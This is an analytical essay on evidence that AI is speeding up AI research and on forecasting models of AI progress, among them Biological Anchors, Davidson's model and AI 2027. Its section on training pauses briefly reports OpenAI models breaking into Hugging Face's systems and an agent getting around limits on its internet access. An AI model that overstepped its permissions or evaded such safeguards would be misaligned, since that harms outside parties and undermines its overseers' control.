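Anthropic has tested its models on tasks closer to AI research. Its *When AI builds itself* describes one that the company repeats for every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the result. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

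The comparison between models is useful, but Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends on how inefficient the original program was and doesn't mean real training would speed up by as much. The test also has a clear goal and a quick way to check success, while researchers often have neither.

A second experiment gave Claude more freedom. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and the score was how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

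Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement at 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which judged the answers and could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

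### What the companies' figures count

Most other evidence comes from AI companies measuring themselves.

| Company | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Median estimate of extra output, from a poll of 130 research staff | About 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, March 2026 |
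| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development (R&D) that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing spent on running coding models internally | Rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

The first two figures measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times everything they merged that year. Engineers may be writing more code themselves, but more likely the remainder includes some of Claude's code and other automatically generated lines, as Anthropic acknowledges.

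The amount of code written has become a less meaningful measure outside Anthropic too. Programmers saved about one billion sets of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year, but the world's output of useful software is unlikely to have grown 14-fold.

The fourfold estimate is more relevant, because staff were asked about the kind of work they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower and cites METR's finding that programmers overestimate AI's help. Other estimates are much lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that the gain is equivalent to Anthropic's staff working about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported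 gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such evidence. Its review of a February 2026 risk report concluded that an earlier staff survey was of little use for judging the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

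Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure how much of the company's R&D work AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate its work from internal messages and other records. It put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above and none at level 5.

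These shares don't measure how much faster the staff work. Suppose they are shares of the staff's time. If the 26% that Claude leads now took no human time and nothing else changed, the staff would work 1.35 times as fast. If the 64% at level 3 also took half as long, they would work about 2.4 times as fast. The index is consistent with either figure, and with a smaller one if supervising Claude takes a lot of time.

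OpenAI's 100-fold rise is also less informative than it sounds, because the share must have started at 1% or less to rise that much. The company also said in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But by its own figures for October, its agents completed only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. Both claims can be true if the intern gets a lot of help, but then any estimate of the time it saves should subtract the time people spend helping it.

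If AI had made researchers several times as productive, AI progress should have sped up at least somewhat. METR's comparisons put recent growth in benchmark scores at 1.4 to 1.9 times the earlier rate, though more computing power could explain part of that increase. Naam sees no acceleration in OpenAI's results on its own research tasks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. This seems the best reading of the evidence, because although the companies' figures all suggest a speedup, the largest ones measure activity or opinion.

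### Frequent releases and fast followers

Leading models now replace one another quickly. New models broke the record on METR's time-horizon tasks at least three times between August 2025 and April 2026. But frequent releases can make research look faster than it is. A company that improves its models by six points in half a year can release one model with the whole gain or three models that each add two points.

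The leading companies are also close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports ratings from Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's 1,481 and DeepSeek's 1,424. The ratings work like those in chess, and the usual chess formula implies that people would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

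Competitors can stay this close partly because ideas spread. DeepSeek publishes its methods and its models' parameters, known as weights, so other laboratories can build on them without repeating all the experiments. This shortens the research cycle for the whole industry even if AI does none of the research, so rapid catching up is poor evidence that AI is speeding up research.

According to Stanford HAI, the best closed model's lead over the best model with published weights grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. If the 3.3% is a difference in Arena scores, the lead was about 48 points, and people would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time. AI tools may have helped the leading companies increase their lead, but those companies also had more money for chips and may have become more secretive.

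### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

I. J. Good, whose early forecasts proved too optimistic, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Writers now often call this process recursive self-improvement, though some use the phrase for any feedback from AI into AI research and others only for research that needs no people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the many terms people have coined for the process.

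Even fully automated research wouldn't necessarily speed up. AI would add to the amount of research, but each further improvement might be harder to find. A simple model of which effect wins assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the research done per month. It also assumes that every doubling of the total research done produces r doublings of efficiency.

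To double efficiency again, researchers then need 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as they needed for the previous doubling. Since they now work twice as fast, the time changes by a factor of

2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2 = 2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup>

The next table supposes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
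| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12.3 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |

When r is 1.2, the model implies that infinitely many doublings would take about four and a half years. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point, but even ten doublings would be a 1,000-fold gain. When r is 0.8, progress gradually slows unless people add more chips or find another way to speed it up. A modest error in r therefore changes the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

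*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result using a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. Improvements build on one another only when this number is above one. In the simplest version of the model, making researchers more productive in general speeds up progress without changing the number, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the feedback is self-sustaining.

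### Estimating the strength of the feedback

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and eight other economists, estimates r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and the AI that helps with research, weighted by how much companies spend on each. The economists assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, which gives an r of 1, on the border between acceleration and slowdown.

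This result depends on the chosen estimate of algorithmic progress. If research effort tripled each year, the estimates in the last section would give very different values.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.6 |
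| Anson Ho's later best guess | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The figure for research effort is uncertain too. Companies don't publish how much they spend on each kind of research input, and staff numbers include people who aren't researchers.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so the economists also need to know how much more research a better model makes possible. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself when r is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point must increase it by about 15%.

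One estimate of the actual gain uses Anthropic's poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when studies had not shown any clear benefit from AI. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to productivity, which is below the threshold. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by nearly half. With no extra chips or staff, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last.

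The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the figure were 1.55, as the Redwood author guesses, each point would add less than 3%. The calculation also combines an uplift reported for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Opus 4.8.

Other errors could make the calculation understate the feedback. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold uplift would exceed it. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average wouldn't show. If all of the fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have added about 19%, well above the original threshold. The economists accept that the gain per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. Two of them call the calculation "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026).

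The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers companies should publish, such as how much computing they used to train their recent models and how much they spend on each part of research. A result below the threshold would mean only that AI's help can't sustain an acceleration alone. Progress could still speed up because companies are adding chips and staff.

### Would a shortage of computing stop it?

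Even if AI wrote code instantly, researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to run. In an earlier example, researchers worked for eight hours between experiments, which took 22 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips or about three on the newer B200. If AI made the researchers' work four times as fast, the whole cycle would fall from 30 hours to 24 on the older chips, a speedup of 1.25 times. On the newer chips it would fall from 11 hours to five, a speedup of 2.2 times. AI assistance and faster hardware therefore reinforce each other, and a forecaster who measured the speedup from AI on old chips would underestimate it on new ones.

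More researchers, human or artificial, would also compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its R&D computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. If every new idea needs its own large experiment, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. This helps a great deal if small experiments are good enough, but much less if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for fewer chips. The paper suggests testing this directly by having a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. It also suggests the cheaper option of asking managers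 how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

AI can also reduce wasted computing. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. The chips would otherwise have kept running jobs that failed, but a few examples like this can't show how much computing AI saves overall.

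Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips. This second feedback loop is slower because a new data centre takes about two years to build. It also depends on investors, who still finance much of the companies' spending.

Gundlach's team found that the transformer helps large models most. If future discoveries are similar, automated researchers could find excellent methods and still have to wait for enough chips to benefit from them. But the economists point out that researchers may have found methods that favor large models because they were looking for them. If computing had stopped growing, they might have looked for methods that worked well at a fixed size.

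AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing. If AI made the first stage 100 times as efficient and the second couldn't be improved, the whole process would be only 1.98 times as efficient. Gains from improving low-level chip code are also limited, because code that runs at half a chip's top speed can at most double in speed. The economists therefore expect bursts of progress that fade when researchers reach the next obstacle.

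Code review is already an obstacle at Anthropic, because staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company argues that AI could speed up research even if it never learns to choose good problems. It says most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this kind of work well. This is plausible, but repeated trial and error uses a lot of computing power, so computing power would matter more if the company is right.

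A burst of rapid progress could also be limited to subjects where a program can check the answers. The two economists writing for METR think AI is more likely to accelerate soon in programming, mathematics and improving training methods than in everything that matters to the economy. A forecaster who saw such a burst and extended it to all kinds of work would repeat the old mistake of generalizing from chess. But the economists find none of the arguments for a limit overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

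### What forecasters expected

In August 2025, METR published a small survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked eight people with AI forecasting experience and ten superforecasters whether progress would become at least three times as fast. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

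| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition in the second row removed most of the disagreement, mainly because it changed the superforecasters' forecasts. But both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose research problems take a day or less, and many already expected this to happen by 2027. Whether AI can complete a long project from start to finish is therefore a more useful sign to watch for.

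The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of events such as world energy use doubling or halving in one year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold acceleration. Many experts took such an acceleration to mean that human-level AI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on this and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

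With 18 people, one or two different participants could have changed the medians, and METR calls the results only suggestive. All eight experts had chosen to work on or think about AI forecasting, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

### Pauses in training

Companies can also decide to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. In September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards.

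A two-week pause in improving models would hardly show on a graph of time horizons. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 8% in two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. If every leading company stopped improving its models for six months, the time horizon would end up at about a third of the value expected from the trend. The loss could be smaller if researchers kept testing ideas on small models during the pause and later used what they learned.

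The effect of a pause also depends on which companies take part. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development but disagreed about how to achieve it. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules.

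Public opposition can slow progress without any agreement between companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters have to estimate the probability of such decisions separately, because a trend line doesn't provide it. A 20% chance of a six-month halt makes the average forecast date just over a month later, although the actual delay would be either six months or nothing.

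## Models and scenarios of AI progress, checked against data

Some forecasters combine several trends in one calculation to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. The best-known example is Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could first afford the compute to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander, who reviewed her report in *Biological Anchors* (2022), thought such a system would probably have to be about as smart as a person.

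### How Biological Anchors works

The model's forecast date is when a developer can first afford the compute needed to train such a system. Epoch AI published a step-by-step explanation of the report in 2022.

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to estimate how much compute it would take to train a comparable AI. But nobody knows what to count as the compute that "trained" the brain, so she used six answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

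| Anchor | What it counts | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The calculation one brain does from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | Training a system as powerful as the brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
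| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for the short horizon, but with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | The calculation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six figures are far too low. GPT-3, then the most advanced model, had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, so even the lowest anchor required 100,000 times as much.

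For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much calculation as a nematode, a tiny worm. The three horizons describe how much experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, while one that runs a company might wait months. Cotra considered these horizons her largest source of uncertainty. They differ from METR's time horizons, which are a separate measure.

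Cotra then estimated what developers could afford from 2025 onwards. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together these make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year:

1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.3 (algorithms) ≈ 2.4

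She also set limits on each trend. Spending on a training run, for example, could not exceed 1% of the largest country's economic output.

The result was a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Two years later she moved it to 2040.

### Checking the growth rates

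In 2025, John Crox compared the growth rates in this kind of model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander used the comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) to explain why Cotra's date now looks too late. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures, because each year developers used 3.6 times as much compute and their algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

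Alexander thinks Cotra came pretty close on spending and the price of compute, which he considers impressive given how large the later data-centre boom was. But she assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold, so this assumption alone made her forecast too low by a factor of about 65.

Cotra warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she spent the least time on. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of AlexNet, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on an image-recognition test but couldn't yet test their ideas on a transformative model. Alexander thinks the study misled her because matching AlexNet was an easy target. Even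 if Cotra had used the study's rate unchanged, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been too low by a factor of about 18 after five years.

Some critics suspect that assuming faster algorithmic progress would not have changed Cotra's forecast, because social pressure would have led her to adjust other numbers until the date seemed respectable. This is hard to rule out for any model with several adjustable numbers. But she knew of only two papers that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, so she had little evidence for a much faster rate.

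The verdict on spending and prices is a little generous, because small yearly errors also compound. Cotra's rates imply that physical compute grows 1.9-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the data. Part of the gap arises because she left out developers' steadily longer training runs. She also meant her rates for the years after 2025 and expected a rapid increase before then, so counting the whole gap as an error would be unfair.

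The 200% figure is only one estimate. Cotra's figure for algorithms would be too low by a factor of 2.6 after five years at Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, and by a factor of about 27,000 at Anson Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year. Most published estimates are well above hers, so she was probably too cautious, but nobody can say by how much.

### Davidson's model and Crox's changes

Cotra's model has a single threshold, and AI does not speed up its own development before reaching it. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced the threshold with a gradual scale, the share of all tasks that AI can do, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was that doing every cognitive task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20% of them.

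In Davidson's model, AI takes over more of the research on chips and algorithms as it crosses this gap, so both improve faster. Investment also rises sharply once AI's economic value becomes obvious. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take more than ten years, but Davidson expected it to take about three. According to Alexander, these additions moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. He thinks the feedback from AI into AI research has barely begun to have an effect, so these additions can't explain why AI has already outpaced Cotra's forecast.

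Crox also ran Davidson's model with new values for two assumptions, changing them separately and then together. With its original values, the version he used gave 2040 as the year when AI could do all economically valuable work.

| Assumptions | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | late 2034 |
| Full automation needs 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> effective FLOP instead of 10<sup>36</sup> | 2032 |
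| Both changes | late 2028 |

Changing the compute requirement moved the date more than changing the growth rate did, though only the growth rate can be checked against data. Crox based the new requirement on his estimate that the best AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of those tasks takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with evidence and also tried figures from 1% to 10%.

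Under the most aggressive of these assumptions, AI would have been able to do every task by the end of 2026. In December it was still far from this. In August, for instance, Anthropic rated none of its own research and development as fully automated. Under the least aggressive assumptions, full automation would come in about 2036. Crox's central scenario was more accurate about nearer events. It predicted that the leading AI companies' revenue would grow between 3-fold and 10-fold in 2025, and revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

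### The part that remains a guess

A forecaster who knew exactly how effective compute will grow would still have to guess how much is enough. The next table shows how long it would take to reach each of Cotra's anchors from a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> effective FLOP in 2025 if growth stayed constant. It leaves out her limits on the trends.

| Anchor | Years at 2.4-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
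|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2 |
| Short horizon | 16 | 6 |
| Genome | 18 | 7 |
| Medium horizon | 22 | 8 |
| Long horizon | 29 | 11 |
| Evolution | 39 | 15 |

Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter less. Developers would reach the lowest and highest anchors 34 years apart at Cotra's growth rate, but only 13 years apart at the later, faster rate. But they could hardly keep up the faster rate long enough to reach the evolution anchor. They would need more than 100 million times as much physical compute as in 2025, far beyond the limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated for a three-month training run.

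There is little reason to think that the anchors are accurate. To set them, Cotra estimated that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this partly on comparisons between other inventions and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander quotes David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate of progress, algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years, so the same answer can't be right at both times.

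Forecasters can also get very different dates from the same model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, recalls putting numbers he thought more accurate into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. So far his date looks better than hers, but a reader in 2020 could only have chosen between them by judging whose inputs were more plausible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at the time that nobody can get a reliable date by averaging guesses about a process they don't understand. He also noted that forecasters have long tended to put human-level AI about 30 years away, a pattern one sceptic calls Platt's law. Cotra's median was exactly 30 years away. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that comparing the report with earlier forecasts did little to undermine it. He saw the model as a way to inform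 people's views on the date, not a complete forecast. Yudkowsky was right to distrust the date, but his argument counts equally against models that give 2028.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Unlike these models, a scenario describes a particular course of events. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, describes each year up to 2026. Nardo (2026) checks its claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that most of the technical ones came true, while most of the political and cultural ones didn't.

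| Claim | Nardo's verdict |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reason, then act as agents | Right |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million | Right |
| The largest training run in 2024 uses about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Right |
| Chatbots talk about their feelings, and companies control what they say | Right |
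| AI propaganda surges | Mostly wrong |
| The internet splits into separate ideological systems, such as one for Christians | Wrong |
| AI censorship and personalised feeds sort people into bubbles | Wrong as described |
| AI persuasion changes people's political views | Probably wrong |

The first of these claims is the most impressive because it describes several new kinds of system in the right order, which nobody could have read off a single trend line. Kokotajlo accepts that he was mostly wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion. Nardo cites an independent evaluation as well as Kokotajlo's own, but the scenario gave no probabilities and many of its claims are vague. For example, Nardo also counts "2026 is the age of the AI assistant" as right, but that claim would be hard to mark wrong.

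Nardo thinks forecasters did well on capabilities because they took exponential trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Forecasters have no similar trend to extend for how voters will react to an accident, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo expects such questions to matter more from now on, so a good record on capabilities may become less useful. The State of AI Report's results fit this pattern. Its predictions about research did better than its predictions about geopolitics, though it made very few about geopolitics.

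Several of the failed claims were about AI's effect on politics. Kokotajlo may have been wrong about AI itself (how persuasive it would be) or about society (how widely people would use AI for propaganda, or how easily voters change their minds).

Nardo also argues that forecasts are getting less precise, because Kokotajlo described one future in 2021 but his team later published wide ranges of dates and different outcomes depending on whether companies cooperate. This argument seems weaker. A single story with no probabilities looks more precise because it leaves out the author's uncertainty.

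### *AI 2027* so far

Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Alexander, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, a leading company has AI that programs better than any human by March 2027. The company then uses that AI to speed up its research and develops superintelligence by about the end of the year.

The AI Futures Project later graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario was too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, for example. The project's later estimates of the pace, which Todd repeats, are between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

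In the scenario, a superhuman programmer arrives about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until early 2028, and at 90% it would take less than 26 months, until late spring 2027.

A single figure for the pace also hides large differences. Todd notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, about 70% higher than the $38 billion the scenario gave its leading company, even though many people considered the scenario extreme. Nardo points out that the scenario also had the Chinese government bringing the country's AI laboratories and computing together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

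The most important part of the scenario, a sudden acceleration in 2027 when AI takes over most of the research, hasn't been tested. Until the end of 2026, the scenario mostly continues existing trends, with some help from AI in research. Someone who expected those trends to continue but thought the acceleration impossible would have made similar predictions for 2025 and 2026. The good results so far are therefore evidence for the trends, but only weak evidence for the acceleration.

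The scenario's title also misleads some readers about when its authors expected human-level AI. Todd explains that they described the course of events they thought most likely, not their median forecast. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year a lower chance, and the years after 2028 a combined 50%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2028. If human-level AI didn't arrive in 2027, that would count against such a forecast but wouldn't refute it.

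Its authors have done much of the grading, so claims that outsiders can check deserve more weight. Outsiders can check Todd's revenue comparison, but his figure for the overall pace comes from the authors. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test influential models as critically as climate and economic models are tested. They suggest challenging the main assumptions, publishing how the results change with each one, and comparing predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in. The field is small, though, and Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on Sarma and colleagues' report.

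### The criticism of the timeline model

*AI 2027* has a companion model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could do very long programming projects. In some runs the horizon doubled at a steady rate, and in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025, the blogger titotal published a detailed critique that concentrated on these accelerating runs. The trouble is that the doubling times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes T months, then

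T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. In the following example, AI has to be able to do tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Months needed with steady doubling | Months needed with accelerating doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 | 28 |
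| 1 minute | 60 | 34 |
| 1 second | 86 | 39 |

With steady doubling, AI that can manage only one-second tasks takes 44 months longer to reach the same target than AI that can manage 15-minute tasks, which are 900 times longer. With accelerating doubling, it takes only 11 months longer. The date in an accelerating model therefore depends mostly on the assumed acceleration and very little on what AI can do today. Titotal also objected that the accelerating curve fitted past data poorly, and that a graph the authors had shared didn't match the curve in their model.

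The authors acknowledged some mistakes and revised the model, but they defended acceleration. They argued that going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. They also pointed out that an AI able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

These are reasonable arguments that growth will accelerate at some point, but they don't show that the acceleration has already started or that 10% is the right figure. If steady doubling continued for another three years before the acceleration began, the dates would be much later. METR's horizons did grow faster after 2024, which is some evidence for acceleration, but a single change of pace doesn't show that doubling times will keep getting shorter.

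Kokotajlo's team has moved its dates in both directions. His median for human-level AI was 2028 when the scenario appeared. By late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030, and a new version of the team's model also gave later dates. In 2026 the team moved its dates earlier again as time horizons kept growing quickly. It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, but a shift of about two years is large for a date that was originally about three years away, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact year in any one update.

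### Slower forecasts

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much later. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute now give central estimates in the 2030s, while the 2023 survey of AI researchers gave 2047. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Crox used Epoch AI's data to reach an earlier date, but Epoch AI has also published a case for timelines of several decades. Kannegieter reviewed Davidson's model at length and, with Davidson's encouragement, published five arguments for later dates.

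Cost is one reason to expect a slowdown. Crox calculated that if compute kept growing at its recent rate, after about 2030 each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to train its next models, and about as much again to serve customers. He thought investors would pay this only if human-level AI seemed very close, so growth slows even in his central scenario. In his slowest scenario, the yearly growth of physical compute falls from 4-fold to 1.5-fold, and algorithms also improve only 1.5-fold a year. Together, these make effective compute grow 2.25-fold a year, slightly slower than Cotra assumed.

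More effective compute may also not give AI every ability it lacks. Davidson's scale assumes a fairly smooth relationship between compute and the share of tasks AI can do. If some valuable tasks need a new learning method, as Erdil thinks possible, AI could do 80% of tasks soon and the rest decades later. Forecasts also depend on whether full automation includes physical work. Designing a better algorithm needs only computers, but replacing electricians and nurses would require factories to build a huge number of capable robots.

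Forecasters who expect slower progress also doubt that AI can speed up AI research much while companies have limited chips for experiments. Crox's central scenario is compatible with their view of the near future, because in that scenario AI's help barely changes the overall pace until AI does more than 80% of the research. Fast and slow forecasts can therefore imply similar results for 2026 while differing by decades on when human-level AI will arrive.

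### What a wrong date can teach

Even when its date is wrong, a model can still be more useful than an opinion because its assumptions can be checked separately. When AI researchers moved their median date for HLMI 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, nobody could tell which of their beliefs had changed. Cotra wrote down each assumption, so Crox could compare her growth rates with data and find the one that was furthest off. In the simplified calculation above, raising only algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold a year, moves the medium-horizon date from 2047 to 2036.

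This kind of check works only for assumptions that are in the model. Cotra's model had no term for longer training runs or for the compute that reasoning models use on each answer. A correct date wouldn't prove the assumptions right, because errors can cancel out. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, Cotra's median will look excellent, but the most likely explanation will be that she greatly underestimated both how fast algorithms would improve and how much compute would be needed.
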